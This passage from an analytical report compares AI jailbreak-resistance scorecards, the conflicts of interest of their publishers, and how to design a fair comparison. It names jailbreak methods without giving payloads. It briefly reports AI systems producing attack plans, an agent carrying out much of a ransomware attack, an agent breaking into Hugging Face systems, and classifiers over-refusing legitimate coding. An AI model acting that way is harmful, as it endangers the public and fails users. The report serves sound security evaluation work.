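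The tests agree less about the top-scoring models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so its results don't separate them, while F5 scored them 11 points apart in July. In August, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 were within 0.61 points of each other on F5's CASI, and F5 Labs noted how thin the lead was. But in Chen and colleagues' browser test, adaptive attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Haiku 4.5 as against Sonnet 5. Someone choosing between those two for a browser agent would not see that difference in their CASI scores.

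F5's later results also fit the outside study in which a persuasive message worked far more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. On F5's list, Fable 5 was slightly ahead of Sonnet 5 in August, while Fable 5.1 was almost 6 points behind Sonnet 5 in November. Comparing each model with Sonnet 5 within the same round avoids treating the two rounds as one test. However, F5 ran Fable 5.1 at maximum effort and didn't give a setting for Fable 5.

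### Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis

Gray Swan reported on three new models in mid-November. The table gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The two tests put the models in the same order, but they share a publisher and a general method. None of the three models is in F5's late-November top ten. In July, FAR.AI also found OpenAI's models ahead of Google's, but it tested older models, so this is weak support at best. One model's results are an unreliable guide to those of another in the same family anyway. In Gray Swan's November contest, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4 percent of attempts succeeding. Nemotron-3 Ultra, from the same family, was fifth on F5's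 August list with 94.65 points.

Gray Swan and FAR.AI disagree about whether models are better protected against biology or chemistry requests. In all three of Gray Swan's reports, biological safeguards broke more often than chemical ones. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in chemistry for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in biology for either. This could be due to the difficulty of the requests or to FAR.AI's judge, which missed 33 percent of the successful biology attacks that people had identified, more than in any other domain. Finding no universal jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence of protection in biology than in the cyber domain, where the judge missed 11 percent.

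*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on December 1, presents the newest index. The index tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models on local machines without safety filters. Leaving the filters off reasonably imitates a determined attacker, since anyone who downloads a model can do the same. But an open model might therefore rank lower on this index than on a scorecard that tests a hosted, filtered copy, even if neither publisher made a mistake. The index also counts over-refusal, though it gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. A low correlation with F5's or FAR.AI's scores would be hard to interpret, because the index is meant to measure something different.

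### Rank correlations within F5

FAR.AI and F5 have only three models in common in either month, too few for a useful rank correlation. F5's two indexes, CASI and the agentic score (ARS), have more. Both come from one company, so they should agree more readily than two rivals' tests. With *n* models and a difference of *d* places between each model's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

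It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, with 0 for no relation. In July 2026, seven models were on both of F5 Labs' lists, and the only difference was that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 Nano had swapped fifth and sixth place. The sum of the squared differences is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/336, or 0.96. Other months look quite different:

| Edition | Models on both top tens | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
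| September 2025 | 9 | 0.33 |
| May 2026 | 8 | 0.57 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 0.79 |
| July 2026 | 7 | 0.96 |
| August 2026 | 4 | 0.00 |

In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first among these nine models on CASI but sixth on the agentic score, while Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked sixth on CASI and second on the agentic score. The zero correlation in August makes the disagreement look larger than it is. In July, the correlation for the same four models would have been 0.8, assuming that Qwen3.5-397B, which was missing from the July agentic list, scored below the other three. It fell to zero after one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each list. The gap between the two models was 0.8 points on CASI and 1.7 on the ARS.

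The figures also leave out any model that did badly on either test. Including models that did badly on both would raise the correlation, because two tests are more likely to rank Grok 4.5 below Claude Fable 5 than to put two leaders in the same order. Other models, such as Qwen3.5-4B, would lower it. In July, Qwen3.5-4B was fifth on the agentic list with 91.04, but F5 gave it a CASI of only 58.

For its own tests, Cisco recommends that people review any model whose attack success rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between two test regimes. That cutoff doesn't apply directly to indexes with hidden weights, but a 33-point gap between two scores is still a good reason to find out which attacks worked.

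Timm and colleagues found much closer agreement between their random and expert attacks. For Grok and Gemini, the average success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain. Both sets used the same techniques, requests and judge, so the correlation shows how consistent a test's results can be when little else changes.

### What a match between tests is evidence of

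In July 2026, F5 Labs argued that CASI measures "something real," citing research on Adversarial Tales, the story-based jailbreak described earlier. The jailbreak succeeded least often against Claude Haiku 4.5, at 35 percent, and Anthropic's models were the most resistant family. F5 Labs wrote that the most resistant models were also the ones at the top of its list.

However, F5 had added Adversarial Tales to its own test that same month, so some agreement with research on that attack was to be expected. Haiku 4.5 also led the June list, which came out before the change. The research and F5's rankings agree less about other models. Qwen and Llama were the least resistant families in the research, yet Qwen models held three places in F5's June top ten, two of them ahead of GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.5. This may be a difference between generations, because F5's three were from the newer Qwen3.5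 series, while the weakest Qwen model in the research was Qwen3 Max.

The next month's featured attack didn't match the CASI ranking. Morality Dilemma gives a model a misleading ethical rule and asks it to judge an action by that rule alone. It succeeded 44.8 percent of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, 86.7 percent against GPT-5 and 89.2 percent against Claude Sonnet 4, which had led CASI with about 95 points in September 2025. F5 Labs reported these figures in August 2026 but didn't discuss what they meant for its index. Bad moral reasoning arguably isn't a security failure in the usual sense. But if a match with one outside attack counts in CASI's favor, a mismatch with the next should count against it, or at least show that the index doesn't cover that kind of attack.

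Two scorecards can also agree because they miss the same attacks. FAR.AI took most of its techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and CalypsoAI's agents also started from online publications. A developer that had studied this literature closely would do well on both tests, even if its models were no better against unpublished attacks. FAR.AI reduced the problem by writing new versions of published attacks, but it left out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the most robust models.

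The security vendor PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach*, its test of AI agents doing office work, is the only known benchmark to attack Gemini 4 Carbon successfully. If so, any other tests that gave the model a perfect result agreed only because none of them had an attack that worked.

### Models that don't understand the attack

A model can resist an attack because it has good safeguards or because it can't follow the attack. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, scored 86.44 in September 2025, ahead of GPT-5-mini at 84.14 and the full GPT-5 at 82.34. CalypsoAI gave the second explanation for this result and called it the "ignorance is bliss" defense, meaning that advanced jailbreaks fail because small models often can't work out their layered logic.

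The next generation only partly fits this pattern. In April 2026, the full GPT-5.4 had the highest CASI of its family, at 94.36, with Mini and Nano both near 90. On the agentic score the full model came last, with 85.68 against 91.90 for Mini and 87.22 for Nano. Perhaps a smaller model's limited understanding still protects it when an attack takes many steps. The differences could also come from how OpenAI trained each model, and F5 has published nothing that would distinguish between these explanations.

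Low ability can't explain most of the ranking, though. Fable 5 led F5's August list on both security and ability. Among the ten models on that list, the rank correlation between CASI and ability is 0.26, so the more capable models did slightly better on security, if anything. Davies reported a similarly weak relationship in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, with ability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). The objection also doesn't apply to FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 and Sol, since both are highly capable models that should have little trouble understanding a disguised request.

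The reason for an individual model's score still matters. Suppose a tester sends 100 encoded harmful requests to each of two models, and each gives a harmful answer to 10. The first model can decode all 100 requests and the second only 20. Both have an attack success rate of 10 percent, but the second complied with half of the requests it could decode. The second model's rate could rise to 50 percent if an attacker finds a simpler encoding or the developer releases a more capable version with the same safeguards. To detect this risk, a tester could encode harmless requests in the same way and check how many the model answers.

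### Models that refuse too much

F5's and FAR.AI's measures don't penalize over-refusal, so a model that refuses nearly everything also scores high on both. Agreement between their scores therefore doesn't rule out excessive caution.

Caution seems to contribute to some high scores. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet in spring 2025, CalypsoAI suggested that Anthropic had introduced slight weaknesses by trying to make the model refuse fewer harmless prompts. If that is right, some of the older model's lead came from refusing legitimate requests. Anthropic also acknowledged that Fable 5's new classifier flagged some legitimate coding requests. That could be a good tradeoff for a model that can write exploit code, but a company that wants a coding assistant should know about these false positives, which neither the 98.01 nor the $14,000 measures.

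### Do scores predict later breaks?

The most useful evidence would be a study in which a publisher scored a range of models, and independent testers later attacked them with other methods and found that the low scorers broke sooner or more often. No such study appears to exist for any of these scorecards. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 weak only about a week before F5 ranked it last, and both ran automated tests of the same model in the same summer. Their agreement is a good replication, but it is little evidence that scores predict later results.

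The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programs for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced feasible plans for an attack in under 12 hours each. Two helped with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two with an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's summary labels the platforms A to D without matching the letters to names, so nobody can compare these results with a scorecard. Even with names, the results would be a poor test of whether scores predict failures, because all four platforms failed and there was no difference between them to predict.

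GAO assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random, so there was only one chance in six that both bomb plans came from Gemini and Grok. ChatGPT or Claude therefore probably produced at least one of them. A few months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for explosives in any Claude or GPT model it tested, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety." GAO's and FAR.AI's results are compatible because GAO needed only one success, while FAR.AI was looking for an attack that works most of the time. The developers had also released newer models between the two tests.

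Real incidents are even harder to connect to scores. The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension came within three days of the model's release, but F5 and FAR.AI didn't score the model until Anthropic had fixed the problem. When an AI agent carried out much of a ransomware attack in summer 2026, the security company that investigated couldn't identify which model the agent used. An OpenAI agent also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but OpenAI had reduced the model's refusals for an internal test, so a score for a public version wouldn't have applied. Popular models will also appear in more incidents simply because more people use them.

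Davies' results suggest that the time needed to break a system would be a better outcome to predict. The UK institute broke every system it tested, so "broken or not" would again show no differences. The time needed varied enormously, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. If a publisher's scores from before such a test separated the 10-minute models from the 7-hour ones, that would be strong evidence that the scores measure real resistance. F5 has monthly scores going back to February 2025, so it already has half the data for that comparison.

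## What conflicts of interest do scorecard publishers have, and do they bias results?

Most scorecard publishers have something to gain from their results, but which results help them depends on their business. A company that sells protection for AI models benefits when models look unsafe, while a developer benefits when its own models look safer than its rivals'. A tester that works for developers has a reason to score their models generously or keep quiet about bad results, so that it keeps them as clients.

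These interests would distort a scorecard in different ways. A seller of protection has little reason to prefer one unprotected model to another, so its bias would mostly lower every score. If two models should score 90 and 80 and the seller's test gave them 70 and 60, their ranking would still be right, but the need for protection would be exaggerated. A publisher that favors its own or its clients' models can change the ranking. Someone choosing between models should therefore look mainly at the publisher's ties to developers, while someone deciding whether to pay for extra protection should look at what else the publisher sells.

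### Companies that sell protection

SPLX's post on GPT-5 is both a test report and an advertisement. After giving the model's low scores, SPLX wrote that they were "precisely why" companies need a layer of protection such as its own Guardrails product, and ended the post by offering a free scan. SPLX was an independent startup at the time, and Zscaler announced three months later that it was buying the company.

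One of the post's conclusions is more favorable to SPLX's products than the data supports. SPLX wrote that its prompt hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", especially in security and business alignment. Those two scores did rise, but GPT-5's overall score was slightly lower than with the basic prompt, which SPLX said left significant gaps. SPLX appears to have interpreted honest data generously. It printed all the figures, so any reader of the post could notice the problem.

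F5 has a similar interest. It acquired the CASI index when it bought CalypsoAI, a startup that sold red-teaming software. When F5 relaunched the rankings in February 2026, its chief product officer, Kunal Anand, called it "negligence" to put unverified models into critical infrastructure. The press release presented the rankings as a complement to two products, F5 AI Red Team and F5 AI Guardrails. In July, F5's chief executive told the trade magazine CRN that AI was "quite a vulnerable technology today" (Alspach, 2026, *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity*). F5 had just launched a platform that combines red-teaming with guardrails, and the article describes an "enormous market" for AI security.

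A seller can use even an accurate score as a sales argument when it also decides which scores are acceptable. In April 2025, CalypsoAI wrote that GPT-4o mini, which scored 41, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 27, were well below "our acceptable threshold". It recommended additional safeguards for both models but didn't give the threshold.

The public rankings are less alarming than this interest might suggest, because F5 displays the ten best scores rather than the worst. The short list serves a different commercial purpose. When CalypsoAI cut its list to ten in April 2025, it said that a leaderboard should draw attention to the leading models, and that customers of its red-teaming product could see all the others, including which types of attack work on each. The free page F5 inherited therefore leaves out much of what a careful buyer would want to know.

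F5 Labs has since published what it describes as the underlying data in a public repository, to support transparency and independent analysis. That is a real concession for a company that sells such data. How useful the data is for checking bias depends on whether the files cover models outside the top ten and give separate results for each attack.

SPLX and CalypsoAI both sold protection in 2025 and so shared a commercial interest, yet SPLX rated GPT-5 worse than GPT-4o and CalypsoAI rated it much better. CalypsoAI's favorable rating gave customers less reason to buy guardrails for GPT-5, so a wish to alarm customers can't by itself explain what either company published.

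### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests models from OpenAI and its competitors. The companies didn't disclose the price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Promptfoo had 23 employees. More than 350,000 developers had used its tools, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on them, according to Webster and D'Angelo in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses.

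OpenAI promised existing users that it would keep building the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that the software would stay open source and keep supporting a diverse range of models and providers. By April, Promptfoo's public code page described the company as "now part of OpenAI" and still offered the software under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it.

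The license is a useful protection. If OpenAI removed an attack that worked too well on its own models, users could see the change in the code and keep the older version. But the license covers only code that Promptfoo has already released. It doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep adding good attacks, and it doesn't cover the hosted service that can write attacks for users who don't generate their own. Users can switch off this remote generation, though, and choose a different grader.

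Neither the founders nor OpenAI announced a separate board or outside committee to oversee tests of competitors' models, or said who would decide whether to publish an embarrassing result about an OpenAI model. The clearest change since the purchase has been in Promptfoo's reach. In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended as its replacement Promptfoo, which many companies use to compare OpenAI with its rivals. Evals became read-only for existing users on October 31 and was scheduled to shut down on November 30, according to *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026).

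Small technical choices in Promptfoo matter more because so many people use it. Its guide to testing with OpenAI's models, *OpenAI*, lists GPT-6 Sol as the default for built-in grading. If a user keeps that default while comparing an OpenAI model with Claude, an OpenAI model judges both, in software that OpenAI owns. This could favor the OpenAI model, although the evidence on such bias in safety tests is mixed. Users can change the default, but many won't. The default may have nothing to do with OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, since many testers use OpenAI's models as judges.

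Another example is the sample file for comparing two models in Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Foundation Models*. It pairs OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 2026, with a version of DeepSeek R1 from May 2025. Someone may simply have updated one line and not the other. But anyone who ran the sample as written would be testing an OpenAI model against a much older competitor, even though none of the data would be false.

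Before the purchase, Promptfoo was willing to criticize OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Promptfoo began testing it immediately. One multi-turn attack succeeded 78.5 percent of the time, according to a summary of D'Angelo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. A fair check on Promptfoo's independence would be whether it tests OpenAI's new models as quickly and reports the results as bluntly under its new owner. A gap in the reports would not prove interference, because the staff may be busy with Frontier.

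OpenAI is also trying to build a substantial cybersecurity business and was in early talks to buy the security firm Trail of Bits, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* (October 2026). It therefore has reasons to make its own models look safe and to make its customers worry about the agents they build. These incentives are compatible if the worry is about competitors' models.

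### Testers that work for developers

*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI put up the $300,000 in prizes for the contest Gray Swan launched in October. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, and participants sign nondisclosure agreements. The public can't know how those models did unless someone chooses to publish the results.

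Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI's board through co-founder Zico Kolter, who joined it in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. The company sells protection too. Agent Security Index lists Cygnal, which guards AI systems while they run, alongside Gray Swan's testing product, Shade. So Gray Swan has an interest in its clients scoring well and in people generally seeing AI systems as dangerous.

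Gray Swan's published results show no obvious bias. Its tracker put two new OpenAI models ahead of a Google model in November, but both companies are clients, so a wish to please clients wouldn't explain the order. Favoritism toward OpenAI in particular is hard to reconcile with an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which attacks succeeded more than four times as often against GPT-5.1 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Even if clients did do better than other developers overall, the cause would be unclear, because a developer that pays for testing probably also spends more on fixing what the testers find.

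FAR.AI is a nonprofit that doesn't sell guardrails, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls its ranking independent. But FAR.AI's funders have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5's safeguards for OpenAI before its release. Its ranking put one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model well ahead of models from Google and xAI. F5, which has different interests, produced the same order for the models both organizations tested, so favoritism is not the most likely explanation.

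FAR.AI also has an interest in policy. It launched the ranking together with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards, based on defenses some developers already use. A large gap between the best and worst models is the strongest argument for such a standard, so FAR.AI could be quicker to notice evidence of a gap, even if it sincerely believes the argument.

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to businesses and private benchmarking to AI companies, and says nobody can pay for a place in its public rankings. Its early investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross went on to work for Meta. The firm's position resembles Gray Swan's, though it is less directly involved in building safeguards. Its safety index is only a few days old, so there is almost nothing to check for bias yet.

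Ties can also form after a tester has built its reputation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, lists the AI research company Goodfire as one of four outside groups chosen to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. OpenAI had also explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire doesn't publish a security scorecard, but its case shows that one developer can own part of a tester while another considers buying it. OpenAI's rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

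Takeovers are common among scorecard publishers and toolmakers. Anaconda, a software company, announced in August 2026 that it was buying Enkrypt AI, and the security company CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Dreadnode, another red-teaming firm. A startup that hopes to be bought has reason to avoid offending possible buyers. A publisher's ownership can change between editions of its scorecard, so it is worth checking each time.

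### How accurate results can give a biased picture

A publisher can favor one side by choosing attacks that suit its purpose, without inventing or altering anything. In He and colleagues' tests, whether GPT-4o ranked above or below OpenAI's open-weight models depended on the attack, so a publisher could truthfully report either order and leave out the other.

Publishers have similar freedom in choosing test settings. Thinking helped Claude Opus 4.8 in one of Anthropic's tests and hurt it in another, so a rival could pick whichever combination of test and setting made the model look worst. Developers also choose which measurements to put in their own reports. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compared Anthropic's 153-page report on Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page report on GPT-5 and judged both companies' metrics valid but incomplete.

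A developer can choose which models to compare in a way that favors its own, by testing its newest model against a rival's previous one or leaving out the rival that would have won. F5 follows a more neutral rule of testing popular models and those its customers deploy, but customers' needs still have some influence over what the public sees.

The timing of a test can raise or lower a model's score, even if the test itself doesn't change. SPLX tested GPT-5 within a day of its release, before OpenAI had much chance to adjust its safeguards. FAR.AI and F5 scored Claude Fable 5 only after Anthropic had repaired a serious weakness. A publisher that wanted a dramatic result could test on the day of release, and a developer could wait until after a repair to invite testers.

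Finally, a publisher can run several tests and report the best one. Suppose attacks succeed 10 percent of the time against each of two models, A and B. A's developer runs ten separate tests of both models, with 200 goals for each model in each test. The difference between the two measured rates would be zero on average, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.1 × 0.9/200) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

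The most favorable of ten such results lies about 1.54 standard errors from the average. By publishing only that one, the developer would give A an average lead of about 4.6 points, even though the models are equally vulnerable and the published data are accurate. A seller of protection could likewise publish only the most alarming of ten results for one model, which would raise its apparent attack success rate from 10 percent to about 13 percent on average. If the tests used different kinds of attack, the results would vary more and selecting among them would have a larger effect.

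Publishers don't always use this freedom in their own favor. OpenAI published GPT-5.6's near-perfect result against GPT-Red's direct injections alongside much worse results on attacks held out of training. Anthropic disclosed how sharply the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 rose with repeated attempts.

No study appears to have measured how much publishers' interests bias AI security scorecards. The agreement between F5 and FAR.AI is some evidence against severe bias in how a few models are ranked, but it would not reveal whether publishers score every model too low. Researchers could measure the effect by collecting many tests of the same pairs of models and comparing results from testers who have a stake in one of the models with results from those who don't, as medical researchers have done with drugs.

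### What happens in industry-funded drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the findings of 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. By the first ratio, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of sponsored studies would.

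The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard quality checks such as proper randomization, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. SPLX's statement about its prompt hardening is a small example of the same problem.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that the same psychiatric drug appeared about 0.15 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial. Because companies might fund trials of drugs that are more likely to work, the paper compared trials that tested the same drug against the same alternatives. Differences in trial design and patients explained little of the effect. The effect shrank as rules requiring companies to register trials in advance took hold, which suggests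 that unpublished results were an important cause.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) showed how much unpublished results can matter in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, including trials that never appeared in a journal. Turner's team compared the agency's verdicts with what the companies had published:

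| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 percent) appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51 percent of all the trials positive. The drugs still worked better than a placebo, but the published trials made their effect look 32 percent larger than the full set did.

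The closest parallel to a model ranking is a trial that compares rival drugs directly. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics and found that about 90 percent of the sponsored ones favored the sponsor's drug. Their paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, describes the contradictory results. The likely causes they identified included the doses chosen for the competing drug and the choice of patients. An AI developer that chooses a rival model's reasoning setting is in much the same position as a drug company that chooses a rival drug's dose.

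### What happens when borrowers pay for their credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Rating agencies once earned their money from investors who read the ratings, but the largest agencies now charge the borrowers they rate. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in the 1970s. When Moody's charged borrowers and S&P still charged investors, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where a conflict of interest would matter most.

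This is unusually good evidence because Moody's ratings of the same bonds served as a control. An improving economy should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it wouldn't explain why S&P's caught up with Moody's.

A rating agency has more room to be generous when outsiders can't see its judgments. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, bundles of debt that banks divided into safer and riskier parts. A leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger share of the bundle than its own model supported, by about 12 percentage points on average. Bundles with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. This doesn't prove that fees caused the adjustments, but it gives reason to worry about undisclosed weights in a security index.

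Side business and ownership are also linked to favorable ratings. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that Indian credit rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them, and that those companies defaulted more often than others with the same rating. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's ratings were more favorable, relative to S&P's, for companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments. A tester with consulting contracts is in a similar position to the Indian agencies. Promptfoo's tie to the developer that owns it outright is closer than Moody's tie to the companies its shareholders had invested in.

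### How far the comparison carries

The drug trials are most relevant to developers that compare their own models with competitors', but they also apply to vendors that test their own protection. In SPLX's GPT-5 post, the hardened prompt is the counterpart of a company's new drug, so the comparison between the hardened and basic prompts deserves the most distrust. The low score for the model without any prompt is more like a company's description of how serious the disease is. The credit ratings are most relevant to testers whose clients or owners are developers.

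The effect sizes don't carry over, so nobody can use the ratio of 1.27 to correct a scorecard. Bias should be easier to catch in scorecards than in drug trials, because an outsider can rerun a set of prompts in an afternoon. A drug trial can take years and cost many millions of dollars, so few people will repeat it. However, outsiders can only rerun attacks they have, and F5, FAR.AI and Gray Swan all have good reasons not to publish everything.

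AI security also lacks some of the records that made the other studies possible. Turner's team could count unpublished trials because the FDA had received them all, but no agency holds a complete list of the tests AI vendors and developers have run. Researchers can compare credit ratings with later defaults, but nobody has yet systematically checked security scores against later break-ins. Bias in scorecards might be smaller than in medicine or finance, but it would still be harder to measure.

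A borrower pays a credit rating agency for the rating itself, whereas a developer usually pays Gray Swan for private testing to find real faults before criminals do. Flattering results would make that testing less useful to the developer, which gives the tester a reason to be accurate. That incentive is weaker when the results are public and the client mainly wants to advertise them.

### The case for testing by vendors

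The companies with conflicts of interest are often the ones that know the most. Finding new attacks on well-protected models takes skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do it now that testers have to set up realistic environments for AI agents instead of fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan has kept together a community of about 15,000 people, and prize money from AI developers pays for attacks on the developers' own models that might otherwise go undiscovered.

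Vendors' tests also tend to be more current than academic ones. F5 updates its attacks every month and has over a year of attack data, while some of the academic experiments described earlier used models that were years old. A company choosing a model may reasonably prefer a current test from a publisher with a known conflict of interest to an impartial test of a model that is no longer sold.

Ties to developers can improve the tests. Without such ties, a tester couldn't examine a model before release or with its safeguards removed. CalypsoAI said it would report weaknesses to developers and work with them on fixes, so its tests could make models safer even for people who never saw its rankings. Joining OpenAI gave Promptfoo more resources and access to the company's internal research. A developer's staff may also find faults that no outsider could.

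A security vendor's interest in bad news can also be useful, because it motivates the vendor to look for weaknesses that developers have reasons to overlook in their own products. Courts rely on opposing lawyers for a similar reason. The arrangement works best when readers see both sides, as they could in summer 2025, when SPLX's criticism of GPT-5 drew public replies from OpenAI and more favorable results from other testers.

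Vendors also have reputations to protect. Their customers are security teams, many of whom can test a model themselves and would notice if a product reported faults that didn't exist. A vendor that wrongly praised a model could lose a customer after the first serious attack. But reputation is a weaker safeguard when mistakes stay hidden. The credit rating agencies had far older reputations than any AI security company, and their ratings were still more favorable where their fees were higher.

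The publishers' best defense is that an attack works regardless of the motives of whoever found it. If SPLX shows that a disguised request gets GPT-5 to give harmful instructions, others can send the same request to check. Promptfoo provides a command for running the tests behind its published model reports, so users can confirm a fault without trusting the company's owner. It also invites users to send in results for models it hasn't covered.

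If readers can reproduce an attack, the publisher's conflict of interest doesn't undermine the claim that the fault exists. Reproducing the results only partly answers the concern about an attack success rate, because someone still chose which attacks to count, and about a ranking, because someone also chose the models and their settings. A hospital that learns from a vendor's report how to make its chatbot leak patient records should try the attack and fix the fault, whatever the vendor sells. If the same report says that a rival chatbot is twice as safe, the hospital has good reason to ask who paid for the comparison and what other tests they ran.

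## What would make a comparison of models trustworthy?

A publisher with an interest in the result can still make a trustworthy comparison if it settles the important choices before seeing any results and lets outsiders check the work afterward. Suppose an insurance company is choosing between two models, A and B, for an assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies. It wants to know which model is easier to attack with a hostile email.

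### Planning the test

The insurer should first write down its claim, because different claims need different tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates comparisons between models from claims that one model's safeguards are strong enough. To compare models, the tester keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test whether safeguards are strong enough, the tester has to use the best attack a realistic adversary could mount.

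FAR.AI's static attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute found one that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that reapplied the jailbreak throughout a conversation. FAR.AI's result is still good evidence that GPT-5.5 is harder to break than Grok 4.5, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-5.5 is secure.

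The insurer is making a comparison, and the threat it has in mind is a stranger who can send an email and wants the assistant to reveal another customer's details. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the threat this precisely and then checking that every goal in the test is actually harmful. Two employees could read the goals and remove any the assistant could properly fulfill, such as telling customers their own policy numbers.

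Next, the insurer fixes the model versions, system prompt, reasoning effort and filters it would deploy. OpenAI adds the "harness", the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and retries. The insurer also fixes the attacker's budget. In a UK AI Security Institute test of models' hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and a model that writes attacks might gain as much.

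A fair comparison can use different prompts for different models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, published *Best Practice* in 2026. It recommends always scoring every model's outputs with the same criteria and graders, but allows prompts to vary when the aim is to draw out each model's best performance. By the same reasoning, an adaptive attacker may write different emails for A and B, as long as it has the same skill and number of attempts against both.

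The insurer could therefore run two tests. In the main test, it would develop 500 hostile emails on other models, so that they don't favor A or B, and send each email once to both. In a smaller test, the same attacking model would make 20 attempts at each goal against each model. The insurer would log every attempt, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that testers often can't repair a flawed comparison afterward without very detailed records. It would also write down beforehand how it will analyze the results, so that it can't pick the most convenient method later.

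### Analyzing the same attacks as pairs

Suppose the main test gives these results:

| | Succeeds against B | Fails against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against A | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Fails against A | 22 | 408 | 430 |
| Total | 52 | 448 | 500 |

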